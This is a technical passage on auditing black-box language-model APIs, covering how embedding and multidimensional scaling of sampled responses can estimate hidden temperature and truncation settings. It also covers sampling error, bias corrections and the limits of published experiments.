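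Interpolating between reference settings is accurate under two conditions. The mirror must be Lipschitz, meaning that changing the settings by δ moves the map point by at most Cδ for some constant C. The reference grid must also become dense, so that the diameter of its largest triangle shrinks to zero. Each flat triangle then stays close to the true surface, because the interpolation error is at most C times the triangle's diameter.

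The remaining conditions let the auditor recover the settings from the map. The mirror must have as many dimensions as there are settings (c = d), and it must be invertible, so that no two combinations of settings share a point. The smallest singular value of its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, must also be at least some a > 0 everywhere. This value is the slowest rate at which the map point moves as the settings change in any direction. Since distances on the map equal dissimilarities, every small change of settings must produce at least a proportionate change in the answers.

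In the simulation, the slope of 2(0.1 + x)² is 4(0.1 + x), which rises from 0.4 at x = 0 to 4.4 at x = 1. If sampling error moves a point by 0.04 along this axis, the estimated setting can therefore shift by 0.07 near x = 0 but only by 0.009 near x = 1. Without the 0.1 in the formula, the slope would be zero at x = 0 and the condition would fail.

The requirement that c = d is hard to meet in practice. For the real answers, where the settings were temperature and an instruction weight (d = 2), a standard criterion for choosing c suggested c = 5. The map points then form a two-dimensional sheet in five-dimensional space, a case that Theorem 3 doesn't cover. The theorem could probably be extended to such sheets if the map points of distant settings stayed apart, because the proof mainly needs a lower bound on how far the map point moves when the setting changes.

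The proof compares the true surface f with the fitted surface f̂. Write ŷ for the service's point on the estimated map, after rotating the map to line up with the true one. The lower bound on the Jacobian converts a distance on the map into a distance between settings, and the triangle inequality splits it into three parts:

|x̂ − x*| ≤ (1/a) |f(x̂) − f(x*)| ≤ (1/a) ( |f(x̂) − f̂(x̂)| + |f̂(x̂) − ŷ| + |ŷ − f(x*)| ).

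The first part is an error in the fitted surface, and s is the largest such error. The last part is the error in placing the service's point, p. The middle part is the gap between the service's point and the nearest point of the fitted surface, so it is at most the gap at x*, which is at most s + p. The total is therefore at most 2(s + p)/a. Theorems 1 and 2 show that p and s tend to zero.

The bound on p has to hold for this particular point, and Theorem 1 controls the error at every point. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Latent Euclidean Embedding from Relational Data*, distinguish this kind of guarantee from one that controls only the average error. A small average error would not help an auditor much if most of the error fell on the one unlabelled sample.

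Dividing by a also requires the straight line between the two map points to stay within the mapped region. If the region were shaped like a C, two settings at opposite tips could be close on the map even though the path between them through the region was long. The estimator would still be consistent, because a continuous one-to-one map on a closed, bounded set has a continuous inverse. But its error at a given sample size could be much larger than 2(s + p)/a.

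### Settings that share a point

A setting is identifiable if no other allowed setting or model yields the same response distribution. Theorem 3 assumes that a single model's settings are identifiable, but a mirror can exist even when they aren't. In another simulation by Baum and colleagues, two settings between 1 and 10 determined the mean of a normal distribution, which was 0.1 times the squared distance from (5.5, 5.5). The procedure recovered the bowl-shaped surface well, but (1, 5), (5, 1) and six other grid points all have a mean of 2.05, so no one could tell them apart even with a perfect map.

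Near-greedy decoding creates the same problem. At T = 0.2, "red" has probability .993 in the toy vocabulary, so top-p values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 all leave it as the only word and give identical answers. If the software applies top-p 0.9 after temperature, every temperature below 0.44 also gives only "red". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that temperature also has no effect under top-k with k = 1. A whole region of settings therefore shares one point on the map. The auditor could accurately report the region, but the nearest-point search returns only one setting.

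Truncation also breaks the smoothness conditions. At T = 1, any top-p value between .665 and .910 keeps "red" and "blue", so changing p within this range has no effect and the lower bound on the Jacobian fails. Raising p past .910 suddenly adds "green", which violates the Lipschitz condition. Over a long answer, the thresholds differ from token to token, so many small jumps may approximate a smooth curve. Top-k takes only whole numbers, so no grid of its values can become dense. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't apply to top-k, though the auditor can still match the service to the nearest reference value of k.

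Temperature and top-p can also be confused with each other. Suppose a text embedding maps "red" to 1 and both other words to 0. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 without truncation raises the probability of "red" from .665 to .731, and so does top-p 0.9 at T = 1, so the two embedded distributions match to three decimal places. An embedding that separated "blue" from "green" would reveal the difference, because "green" appears in 6% of answers at T = 0.8 and never under top-p 0.9. A second prompt could also distinguish the two settings. If only two words are possible, with logits of 1 and 0, top-p 0.9 keeps both, so the likelier word has probability .731 under top-p 0.9 at T = 1 and .777 at T = 0.8 without truncation.

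Some evidence suggests that real text behaves this way. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) used language models in place of participants in user-experience research. Reducing either temperature or top-p to 0.2 had no significant effect on the simulated clicks or closed-ended answers, and open-ended answers were slightly more diverse at the higher baseline values. These are summary measures, so a text embedding might still separate the two settings, but an auditor shouldn't assume that each setting has its own direction on the map.

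Truncation rules can resemble one another too. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) logged how many tokens each rule kept at every step while ten models wrote long texts. At temperature 1, min-p, Top-H, P-less and top-nσ kept a median of one token. Two rules produce the same token at any step where both keep only the likeliest one, so the auditor has to use the other steps to tell them apart.

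The effect of top-p depends heavily on temperature. Roush and colleagues found that top-p with p = 0.9 kept a median of two tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. An auditor who wants to recover both settings therefore has to sample them in combination, because results for top-p at one temperature are a poor guide to another. Engines also differ in the order in which they apply the two settings. Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, but llama.cpp truncates first by default, so its set of allowed tokens doesn't grow with temperature. A reference grid collected on one engine could give wrong readings for a service whose engine uses the other order. The mismatch is probably smaller at common settings. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, although accuracy can stay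 the same while the wording changes.

A prompt with one likely answer reveals almost nothing about any setting. If the likely answer's logit is 10 higher than the only alternative's, the alternative has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 500 million at T = 0.5. Even at T = 1, an auditor would need tens of thousands of answers to expect to see the alternative once.

A hidden system prompt, an instruction that the provider adds before the user's message, can make the estimate wrong without any sign of error. Suppose it raises the logit of "red" in the toy vocabulary from 2 to 3. At T = 1, the service then answers "red" 84.4% of the time, "blue" 11.4% and "green" 4.2%. The auditor has built a reference curve without the instruction, using average vectors with one axis per word. The nearest point on that curve is at about T = 0.53, a distance of .028 from the service's point.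 With 100 answers, sampling error alone typically moves the service's point by about .05, so the auditor would report roughly half the true temperature and have no reason to doubt it. Adding the instruction to the reference grid would fix this, but the auditor would have to guess the instruction, because possible system prompts don't form a numerical range that a grid could cover.

### Placing a sample on a fixed map

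The recovery procedure scales every sample again whenever the auditor adds a new one, which shifts the references. In the earlier example they moved from −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3 to −1.5, −0.5 and 1.5. An auditor who checks a service every month may prefer a fixed map, so that readings are directly comparable. Statisticians call placing a new sample on a fixed map out-of-sample embedding, and Gower first studied it in 1968.

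The simplest approach is projection. Bengio, Paiement and colleagues, in *Out-of-Sample Extensions for LLE, Isomap, MDS, Eigenmaps, and Spectral Clustering*, give a formula that needs only the new sample's dissimilarities to the references. Double centring turns the squared dissimilarities into a list b of estimated dot products between the new point and each reference. The new point's coordinate along axis k is then

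ŷ_k = (1/√λ_k) Σ_i v_ik b_i,

where λ_k is the kth eigenvalue of the original B and v_ik is the ith entry of its eigenvector. For the sample at dissimilarities 2, 1 and 1 from the three references, b is (−8/9, −2/9, 10/9) and the coordinate is 2/3. This is halfway between −1/3 and 5/3, so the estimate is again 0.65.

In tests on 698 synthetic face images, Bengio and colleagues found that the error from placing an image this way was usually no larger than the change from replacing 1 to 4% of the images used to build the map. On a reasonably large grid, the approximation should therefore add little error if the new sample resembles the references.

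If it doesn't, its dissimilarities usually won't fit the existing map, and placing it exactly requires an extra dimension. Projection discards the coordinate in that dimension. Trosset and Priebe (2008), in *The out-of-sample problem for classical multidimensional scaling*, proposed a method that tries to preserve the missing distance. It keeps the distances between the references fixed and chooses the new position y to minimise

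2 |Xy − b|² + (|y|² − β)².

Here X holds the references' coordinates and β is the new point's squared distance from their centre. The auditor can compute β from the dissimilarities. The first term matches the new point's dot products with the references, and the second matches its distance from the centre. Minimising the first term alone gives the projection.

The two methods can place the same object in very different positions. *Out-of-Sample Embedding with Proximity Data* (Trosset, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares projection with the second method, which it calls restricted reconstruction, on a map with four references at (±5, 0) and (0, ±4). A new object is about 20 units from each of them. Projection puts it at the centre of the map, as if it were an average reference. Restricted reconstruction puts it at either (0, 19.2) or (0, −19.2), which fit equally well. The distance is about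 right, but the direction is arbitrary, so an auditor couldn't read a setting from the position.

Trosset and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general and that the choice depends on whether differences outside the original map matter to the analyst. An auditor can reasonably ignore those differences when estimating the temperature of a known model, but needs them to detect a different model.

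### What a substituted model does to the map

Baum and colleagues suggest the mirror could help detect anomalies, but they don't analyse model substitution. Their theorem assumes that the service's responses come from the same family as the references. The consequences of breaking this assumption are therefore an inference from the geometry, not a published result.

A different model need not produce any of the reference model's response distributions, so its point may lie off the surface, and its distance from the closest match could serve as a warning. However, Theorem 3 requires c = d, and the distance may then be zero even for a different model. A surface with as many dimensions as the map fills a region of it, and any point inside that region matches some setting exactly. For example, with a single setting and a one-dimensional map, every model whose point falls between the two ends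 of the surface gets a plausible temperature.

Suppose an auditor has nine reference temperatures, spaced one unit apart on a line from −4 to 4. A substituted model lies 8 units from the middle reference, the full length of the grid, in a direction perpendicular to the line. When the auditor scales all ten samples together, the squared coordinates sum to 60 along the temperature axis and 57.6 along the perpendicular one. A one-dimensional map keeps only the axis with the larger sum, so it places the substituted model at the middle temperature. Adding references makes this more likely because it increases the sum along the temperature axis, while a single outlier at distance 8 contributes at most 64 to the perpendicular sum.

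With few references, the opposite can happen. Trosset and colleagues give an example with two references at −1 and 1 on a line and a new object 9 units off it. Scaling all three to one dimension puts both references at −3 and the new object at 6, which makes the outlier obvious but removes the difference between the references.

Keeping a second dimension in the nine-temperature example would show the full distance of 8. But with real answers, the reference surface may bend through several dimensions, and these could take up the axes that the auditor keeps. Restricted reconstruction doesn't protect against this error either, because on the one-dimensional map it would put the substituted model at 2 or −2, well inside the grid and at the wrong temperature.

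Calculating the missing distance from the original table is safer. If the dissimilarities are Euclidean, the square of the missing distance is the average squared dissimilarity between the service and the references, minus half the average squared dissimilarity among the references (including the zeros on the diagonal), minus |ŷ|², where ŷ is the projected position. In the example this is 70.67 − 6.67 − 0 = 64, which gives the correct distance of 8. A simpler check is the service's smallest dissimilarity to any reference, which is 8 here, although neighbouring references are only 1 apart.

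Even an honest service's sample will lie some distance from the surface, because of sampling error and the dimensions that the map omits. The auditor can estimate how much distance to expect by removing each reference in turn, treating it as an unlabelled sample, and measuring its distance from the surface. A service whose distance is well above all of the references' distances doesn't fit the reference family.

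An unaltered model could also fall off the surface because of an unfamiliar system prompt, a temperature beyond the edge of the grid or a different truncation order. Tests designed to detect substitution have the same ambiguity. A case study in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared answers at various temperatures and top-p values with answers at a default temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 1.0. The test could detect changes in these settings even though the model was the same.

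A substituted model can also lie on the surface, in which case the auditor gets a wrong temperature and no warning. In the toy vocabulary, the substitute with doubled logits would look like the advertised model at T = 0.5. Another prompt might separate them, but if the substitute's logits were double the advertised model's on every prompt, the two services would give the same distribution of answers, and no amount of sampling could distinguish them. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) notes that estimates based on likelihoods also depend on the choice of reference model.

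## How many responses and prompts the embedding needs

The consistency theorem shows that the estimated setting approaches the true one as the auditor adds reference settings and responses, but it doesn't give the number of responses needed. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain their 100 real responses at each of 81 settings were enough. The number needed depends heavily on the dissimilarity.

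### The Wasserstein guarantee

With n answers per setting and an embedding of q dimensions, Baum and colleagues bound the error in every estimated W1 distance by

(log² n / n)^(1/q).

The bound holds with very high probability once n is large enough, but its exponent makes it useless for text. The embedding model produces vectors with 768 dimensions, so the bound uses the 768th root of the fraction in brackets. At n = 100 the fraction is .212, but its 768th root is .998. Many embeddings scale every vector to length 1, so no two answers can be more than 2 apart, and an error of .998 could hide almost any difference between two temperatures. Halving the bound would take about 10^237 answers per setting.

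The guarantee for the whole map of m settings requires more answers, and it is sufficient for n to grow in proportion to m^(q+1). With m = 81 and a constant of proportionality of 1, this means 81^769, or about 10^1467 answers per setting. Even a grid of three settings would need about 10^367. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about a map made from 100 answers, or from any number an auditor could collect. Such a map could still be accurate, since the actual error may be far below the bound.

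The exponent comes from how the Wasserstein distance pairs answers. A hundred evenly spread points leave gaps of about .01 along a line of length 1 and about .1 in a square with sides of length 1. In a 768-dimensional cube, halving the gaps takes 2^768 times as many points. Most answers therefore have no close partner in another sample, even when both samples come from the same setting. Baum and colleagues note that their rate is close to the best possible for W1 between general continuous distributions, because the expected error itself shrinks only as n^(−1/q).

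### Two simulations on a line

The simulations by Baum and colleagues avoid this problem by using normal distributions in one dimension. For the bowl-shaped surface, they placed 100 settings on a 10 × 10 grid and raised n from 10 to 500. As n rose, the error fell and the estimated surface took on the shape of the bowl. The error fell because the average of n draws from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 typically misses the true mean by 1/√n, which is .32 at n = 10 and .045 at n = 500. The bowl is 4 units deep, so the noise falls from about 8% of its depth to about 1%.

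In the recovery simulation, where x₁ determines the mean and x₂ the standard deviation, n ranged from 10 to 10,000, and the estimates were very accurate by 1,000. But accuracy should vary greatly between settings. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the standard deviation is 2.42 and the mean changes by only 0.4 per unit of x₁. Sampling error in the mean alone therefore produces an error in x₁ of about .6 at n = 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error falls to .19 at n = 1,000 and .06 at n = 10,000. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the standard deviation is .02 and the slope is 4.4, ten draws are enough for an error of about .001. Audits should likewise require more answers at high temperatures, where answers vary more, and wherever changing the setting has little effect on them.

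The simulations show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but they are poor evidence about how many samples text requires. In one dimension, the error falls as 1/√n. The Wasserstein bound assumes more than two dimensions, so neither simulation tests it.

### Ways around the exponent

Baum and colleagues often got small errors without enormous samples. They suggest that real response distributions have extra structure, such as smooth densities, that speeds up convergence.

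Low intrinsic dimension would also help. Answers to one prompt occupy a tiny part of the embedding space. If they lie close to a k-dimensional surface, the error depends on k and hardly at all on the embedding's 768 dimensions. The table gives n^(−1/k), the approximate rate at which the error shrinks for k above 2.

| Intrinsic dimension k | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | .22 | .05 |
| 5 | .40 | .16 |
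| 20 | .79 | .63 |
| 768 | .994 | .988 |

When the intrinsic dimension is 3, 100 answers are useful and 10,000 are much better, but when it is 20, collecting a hundred times as many answers barely helps. The dimension may differ between settings. Near temperature zero, a service may give only a few distinct answers, in which case the error falls as 1/√n. Answers can differ in many more ways at high temperatures, so the Wasserstein distances are probably least reliable there.

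Alternatively, the auditor can change the dissimilarity. Baum and colleagues suggest energy-based distances if the Wasserstein rate is too slow. The energy distance needs only the average distances between and within samples, so it doesn't have to match each answer to a close one in the other sample. For a bounded embedding, the error in the squared distance falls at least as fast as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. With a hundred answers, the error is roughly a tenth of its size with one, while the Wasserstein factor at 768 dimensions barely changes. The difference between two settings must still exceed this error, which the dimension-free rate doesn't guarantee.

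### Guarantees for average answers

The data kernel perspective space (DKPS), which compares average answers, also avoids the exponent. Here n is the number of models or settings on the map, m is the number of prompts, and r is the number of answers to each prompt.

The total variance γ measures noise as the expected squared distance between an answer's vector and the average vector. Averaging r answers leaves an expected squared error of γ/r. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues prove that the map is consistent if this error, averaged over the prompts, tends to zero for every model. If every vector has length 1, γ can't exceed 1, so the map is consistent as long as r grows without limit, however fast the auditor adds prompts and models.

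Another experiment created up to 50 "models" from LLaMA-3-8B-Chat by putting different sentences about the statistician R. A. Fisher before each question. It used up to 174 questions and 50 answers to each, and measured error against the embedding computed from all the data. For a similar total number of answers, adding questions seemed to reduce the error more than adding answers per question.

Consistency still doesn't give an error for a particular budget. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues supply one, with a bound of the form

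error ≤ (K / √λ_d) × (A n/√(mr) + Γ/r).

The error is the spectral norm of the difference between the estimated and true maps after rotation, so no point's estimated position can be off by more than this. Γ is an upper limit on γ, λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue that a d-dimensional map keeps, and A combines several constants. K grows with the number of dimensions. If all the kept eigenvalues are equal, K is about 26 for two dimensions and 59 for five. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in n, provided the second bracket is less than half of λ_d.

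The first term depends only on the number of prompts multiplied by the number of answers per prompt, so 20 prompts with 5 answers each give the same value as one prompt with 100. The second term depends only on r, so extra prompts don't reduce it.

For a fixed number of prompts, Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues conclude that r must grow faster than n². With one prompt and 81 settings, bringing n/√(mr) down to 1 would take 6,561 answers per setting. The requirement may be milder in practice. They show that λ_d grows in proportion to n if the models fall into a fixed number of groups of comparable size. In that case, dividing by √λ_d removes a factor of √n from the first term, so r only has to grow faster than n.

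They tested the bound with simulated 75-dimensional answers to two prompts, using n^2.25 answers per prompt, rounded down. As n rose from 5 to 25, the average error fell from .235 to .149 and the bound fell from 1.590 to .376. The bound held in all 100 repetitions at each n, and they describe it as sharp. But they set one of its constants, C, to .0005 by hand, and their proof requires C to be greater than 1. They set another constant, the maximum length of a vector, too high, using 150 when no vector in their simulation could be longer than 17.3. The bound's apparent sharpness therefore depends on the constants they chose, and an auditor can't use these figures to set a sample size.

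A test with Google's gemma-2-2b-it again used two prompts, and the models had only four distinct sets of average answers. The error fell from .0133 with 8 models to .0064 with 35. The test used n^2.75 answers per prompt for n models, or 304 for 8 models and about 17,600 for 35. The researchers drew these answers with replacement from a pool of 5,623 and treated the map from the whole pool as the truth. The test therefore measures how well resampled answers reproduce the pool, which may differ from the model's true response distribution.

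With valid constants, the bound would give a simple test for change. For example, if every point is within .01 of its true position, two points more than .02 apart must represent different average answers. Without valid constants, the auditor has to estimate the noise from the answers.

### How sampling noise changes the map

Noise does more than blur the map, because it systematically increases distances. Let μ_i be the true average vector at setting i, and write the auditor's estimate as μ_i + e_i. The errors are independent between settings and average zero, and the expected value of |e_i|² is γ_i/r. The dot product of two different estimates is therefore correct on average, but the dot product of an estimate with itself is too large by γ_i/r. Only the diagonal of the table of dot products changes, and double centring gives

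E(B̂) = B + H diag(γ/r) H.

Here B̂ is the matrix from sampled answers, and diag(γ/r) is the diagonal matrix with entries γ_i/r. With several prompts, γ_i is the variance averaged over them. The same diagonal matrix appears in the proof by Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, where it produces the Γ/r term.

Equivalently, noise adds γ_i/r + γ_j/r to the expected squared distance between settings i and j, where γ is the total variance at a setting and r is the number of answers sampled at each. In the toy vocabulary, with one axis per word, γ is .489 at T = 1 and .235 at T = 0.5, and the true distance between the two average vectors is .250. The typical estimate of that distance is .264 with 100 answers at each temperature and .367 with 10, which is about 47% too high.

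The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only raise the eigenvalues of B. If every setting has the same variance, all the eigenvalues rise by γ/r except the zero that double centring always produces. If the variances differ, the noisiest settings, usually the high temperatures, move furthest from the centre of the map.

An auditor could easily mistake this movement for a temperature axis. If temperature changes the spread of the answers but not their average, the true DKPS map is a single point. The sampled map still puts low temperatures near the centre and high ones further out, each in a random direction. Distance from the centre then indicates temperature only if the number of answers is fixed. A service with 25 answers, compared with references that have 100, has four times the usual noise in its squared distances, so it looks hotter than it is. The auditor should collect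 the same number of answers from the service as at each reference setting, as Baum and colleagues' procedure does.

Statisticians have proposed adjusting the eigenvalues to correct for noise. *Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) describes MDS+, which shrinks the eigenvalues before computing the coordinates, and proves that no other method of this kind gives a better embedding as the data grow. In *Modified Multidimensional Scaling and High Dimensional Clustering*, Ding and Sun (2018) transform the eigenvalues based on the dimension, the sample size and the noise, and show that clustering the resulting points can recover every group label with probability tending to one. Adjusting the eigenvalues makes most sense when noise affects all points equally. If the noise grows with temperature, the auditor should probably remove it separately for each setting.

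### Positive eigenvalues and a split-half control

Baum and colleagues found only positive eigenvalues in the table from their real responses, and they take this as evidence that exact Euclidean realizability is a reasonable assumption. The result shows that the estimated distances are Euclidean, but it is weak evidence that the true distances are, because noise tends to remove negative eigenvalues.

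The centre with three leaves, which fits in no Euclidean space, has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −1/4. Suppose noise adds the same amount a to the squared distance between every two points. This adds (a/2)H to B, so every eigenvalue except the zero rises by a/2. At a = 0.5 the negative eigenvalue reaches zero, and all four points fit exactly in a plane, with the leaves 2.12 apart and 1.22 from the centre. With slightly more noise, no eigenvalue would be negative, so the distances would look Euclidean even though the true ones are not.

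The effect can be much stronger for W1 than for average answers. In the extreme case, the answers at each setting spread evenly over a very large number of directions. Any answer from setting i is then about equally far from any answer from setting j, and the square of that distance is close to |μ_i − μ_j|² + γ_i + γ_j. How the answers are paired hardly matters, so the estimated W1 is close to that distance too. The noise term γ_i + γ_j is the same as in DKPS except that it isn't divided by r, so it is 100 times larger with 100 answers. A table of this form has no negative eigenvalues, whatever the true Wasserstein distances are. Real answers are probably less extreme, but 100 points in 768 dimensions may well show some of this effect.

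Suspiciously many of the eigenvalues are also positive. If the true distances fitted exactly in the five dimensions that Baum and colleagues' criterion suggested, 76 of the 81 true eigenvalues would be zero. Any positive estimates beyond the largest five must come from noise or from further dimensions.

A split-half control could help separate the two. The auditor randomly divides each setting's answers into two halves, i₁ and i₂, and measures the dissimilarity between them. Since both halves come from the same distribution, the true value is zero and the whole measurement is noise. For every pair of settings, the auditor then computes

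D²(i₁, j₂) − ½ [D²(i₁, i₂) + D²(j₁, j₂)].

For mean discrepancies, the noise cancels exactly on average. With 20 toy answers at each temperature, split into halves of 10, the expected squared distance is .135 between T = 1 and T = 0.5, and .098 and .047 within the two temperatures. Subtracting half the sum of the within-temperature values from .135 leaves .062, the square of the true distance of .250. For W1, the cancellation is generally only approximate, although it also works in the extreme case above. Averaging over many random splits makes the result more stable, and using both D²(i₁, j₂) and D²(j₁, i₂) makes the table symmetric.

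The correction removes the table's bias toward positive eigenvalues, so directions that contain only noise should have small eigenvalues on both sides of zero. A large negative eigenvalue that persists in fresh samples would be evidence against the Euclidean assumption, and a large positive one would indicate a real axis.

The auditor can remove the bias in the estimated energy distance without splitting the sample, by leaving out the zero distance between each answer and itself when averaging distances within a setting. This gives a U-statistic, which Helm, Ohata and Priebe recommend for estimating energy distances at temperatures above zero.

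### How many prompts

More answers can't help if the prompts are uninformative. Helm, Ohata and Priebe make this precise by writing the squared dissimilarity between two models on prompt q as

Σ_ℓ α_ℓ(q) φ_ℓ(f, f′), with ℓ running from 1 to r.

Here φ_ℓ measures how much models f and f′ differ in direction ℓ. The weight α_ℓ(q), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly prompt q reveals that difference, and a prompt with weight 0 reveals nothing about it. Earlier, r was a number of answers, but now it is a rank, the smallest number of directions that describes all the differences.

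Let ρ be the probability that a randomly chosen prompt reveals nothing about a given direction, taking the direction for which this is most likely. The chance that m independent prompts all miss that direction is ρ^m, so the chance that they miss at least one of the r directions is at most rρ^m. To limit the total probability of failure to δ, Helm, Ohata and Priebe allow δ/2 for missed directions and δ/2 for having too few labelled models. Solving rρ^m ≤ δ/2 gives

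m* = ⌈ln(δ/2r) / ln ρ⌉,

where δ/2r means δ divided by 2r and the brackets round up. For r = 2, ρ = .8 and δ = .05, this is ln(.0125)/ln(.8) = 19.6, so 20 prompts are enough. The table gives m* for other values at δ = .05.

| Rank r | ρ = .5 | ρ = .8 | ρ = .95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 | 72 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 | 86 |
| 10 | 9 | 27 | 117 |

The share of useless prompts affects the number of prompts needed far more than the rank does. An auditor needs less than a tenth as many prompts when half the pool is useless as when 95% of it is. The auditor can estimate both the share and the rank from a pilot study, using a singular value decomposition of a table with one row per prompt and one column per pair of models. Helm, Ohata and Priebe estimated a rank of 1 in each of three auditing tasks.

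The guarantee is too narrow for a temperature audit. It covers only classification into two groups, and it means only that some classifier on the map can beat chance, or come close to the best possible accuracy if the embedding gives every text a different vector. Helm, Ohata and Priebe call extending it to continuous quantities, such as temperature, "non-trivial". They also ran their experiments on language models at temperature zero, where one answer per prompt is enough. At higher temperatures, sampling noise could hide the signal from a prompt with a tiny positive weight, even though the formula counts that prompt as informative.

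More prompts can't make up for a shortage of labelled models either. A synthetic test with rank 10 had 1,024 possible types of model but only 100 labelled examples. The classifier failed to beat chance about half the time, however many prompts it had.

These results suggest spreading a fixed number of answers over more prompts. Baum and colleagues' 8,100 answers would also cover 20 prompts with 5 answers each at all 81 settings. The first term of the DKPS bound would stay the same, and the map would no longer depend on a single question. The noise bias would be 20 times larger, but the auditor can estimate and subtract it with as few as two answers per prompt.

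### Confidence regions for the points

An auditor also needs to know how far a point on the map might be from its true position. In *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling*, Vishwanath and Arias-Castro (2025) draw an ellipsoid around each point so that, with a chosen probability, all the ellipsoids contain their points' true positions at once, up to a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole map.

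Their preferred method is a multiplier bootstrap. It computes a map and the residuals, which are the differences between the observed squared distances and those on the map. It then multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, adds the results to the map's squared distances, and computes a new map from the resulting table. After aligning the new map with the original, it records the largest displacement of any point, relative to that point's estimated uncertainty. Repeating this many times shows how large the ellipsoids must be.

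A test on the locations of 350 US cities, with artificial noise added, aimed for 95% coverage. With normally distributed multipliers, the ellipsoids contained all the cities in 94.3% of trials under additive noise and 95.4% under log-normal noise. A formula based on extreme value theory, which needs no resampling, achieved only 86.1% and 69.0%, respectively.

Distances between response samples violate two of the method's assumptions. The method requires noise that averages to zero, or at least does so after double centring, but sampled answers leave the term H diag(γ/r) H. The split-half correction would correct for this term for average answers.

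The method also requires the errors for different pairs of points to be independent. But every distance from the service uses the same sample of its answers, so an unlucky sample distorts them all. With independent errors, adding reference points averages out the noise, and Vishwanath and Arias-Castro prove that the largest error shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) for n points. With a shared sample, more references can't correct for unrepresentative answers from the service, so the ellipsoids would probably be too small, especially on a large grid. *Fast approximate Bayesian multidimensional scaling with consistency guarantees* (Sheth, Smith and Holbrook, 2026) computes posterior distributions for the coordinates, but it also assumes independent noise for each pair.

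Resampling the answers is safer. The auditor draws a new set with replacement from each setting's answers and from the service's, recalculates all the dissimilarities and estimates the hidden setting again. The spread of the estimates over many repetitions reflects the shared errors. Resampling roughly doubles the noise bias for average answers, because it adds a second round of sampling error. The auditor should therefore split the answers into halves before resampling, so that no answer appears in both, and apply the correction in every repetition.

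## Experiments that embed real model responses

Baum and colleagues tested the recovery procedure on real model responses. Theirs seems to be the only published test that uses a map of this kind to estimate temperature. The test was small, and the estimates were informative but rough. Other researchers have used similar maps to recover different properties of a model, such as its training data or hidden instructions, and their results help to show when the approach works.

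### Temperature and the R.A. Fisher prompt

The statistician Ronald Fisher founded much of his field and also promoted eugenics, so accurate summaries of his work can differ greatly in emphasis. Baum and colleagues asked a language model to summarize his work in two sentences, giving eugenics a stated percentage of the weight. They varied the weight from 10% to 90% and the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which gave a reference grid of 81 combinations, and collected 100 answers for each. They embedded the answers with Nomic Embed, an open text-embedding model, and measured the Wasserstein distance W1 between the embedded answers for every pair of combinations.

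The weight is a useful stand-in for a hidden instruction that changes the content of the answers, although an auditor who writes the prompt already knows the weight and doesn't need to recover it.

On a one-dimensional map, the position moved steadily in one direction as the temperature rose, and also moved steadily as the weight rose. Temperature had its largest effect between 0.4 and 0.6 and a smaller effect towards either end of the grid. One coordinate isn't enough to recover both settings, because a change in weight can produce the same shift as a change in temperature.

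A two-dimensional map separated temperature and weight better. When Baum and colleagues coloured the points by each in turn, the colours changed along different axes, which they describe as roughly orthogonal. This is probably their most encouraging result for an auditor, because in the toy vocabulary a hidden instruction made a service at T = 1 look like one at about 0.53. If an instruction moves the answers in a different direction from temperature, an auditor whose grid includes that instruction can estimate the temperature without confusing the two. However, the evidence is two scatterplots with no measured angle between the axes, and a different instruction might move the answers along the temperature axis.

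Both maps also have fewer than the five dimensions that the standard criterion suggested. The answers could still be changing near the ends of the grid in directions that the one-dimensional map omits, so temperature may matter more there than that map shows.

To test recovery, Baum and colleagues hid the label of one combination at a time and estimated its temperature and weight from its position among the other 80. The estimates rose roughly in line with the true values, but with noticeable bias and variance. The paper shows these results only as a plot and doesn't give an average error. An auditor who always guessed a temperature of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.22 on average across the nine temperatures, and the linear trend suggests the procedure does better than that. The size of the improvement matters because a typical error of 0.05 would let an auditor tell a temperature of 0.6 from 0.8,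 but an error of 0.15 often wouldn't.

Some of the bias comes from the design. Estimates can't leave the grid, so temperature errors are always upward at a true temperature of 0.1 and always downward at 0.9. These two temperatures account for 18 of the 81 combinations. The problem is worse at the four corners. When the corner at temperature 0.1 and weight 10% is left out, for example, the nearest edge of the remaining grid runs from (0.1, 20%) to (0.2, 10%), so even perfect data can't produce the correct answer. A grid that extended well beyond the settings of interest would remove most of this bias.

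The test would be difficult to replicate. Baum and colleagues don't name the model, and they sometimes refer to several models, so the answers may not all have come from the same one. They also don't give the number of dimensions they used for recovery. Their public code implements the methods and reproduces the simulations, but they don't mention releasing the answers.

### The limits of one grid

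The hidden combination came from the same collection of answers as its references, so it shared their prompt and text embedding, and presumably their serving software. It also usually had a neighbour one step away on every side. A real service might run on a different inference engine or add a system prompt the auditor hasn't seen, and the leave-one-out test can't measure the error from such differences. A more demanding test would use unlabelled answers collected separately, on another engine and at temperatures between the grid points.

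The grid also didn't vary top-p, top-k or a repetition penalty, so nobody knows whether the map would separate their effects from those of temperature in real text. The map was most sensitive to temperatures from 0.4 to 0.6, which are mostly below the usual defaults of 0.6 to 1.0. The test included no answers from a known second model, so it can't show whether a substituted model's answers would lie off the surface or be matched to a plausible temperature. Baum and colleagues didn't try the method on a live service with unknown settings either.

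They used only one prompt, and it may be an unusually good one. It lets the model choose which facts about Fisher to mention, so temperature can change much of the response. But it asks for only two sentences, which leaves little room for the effects of temperature to accumulate, and a prompt that asked for a page might work better.

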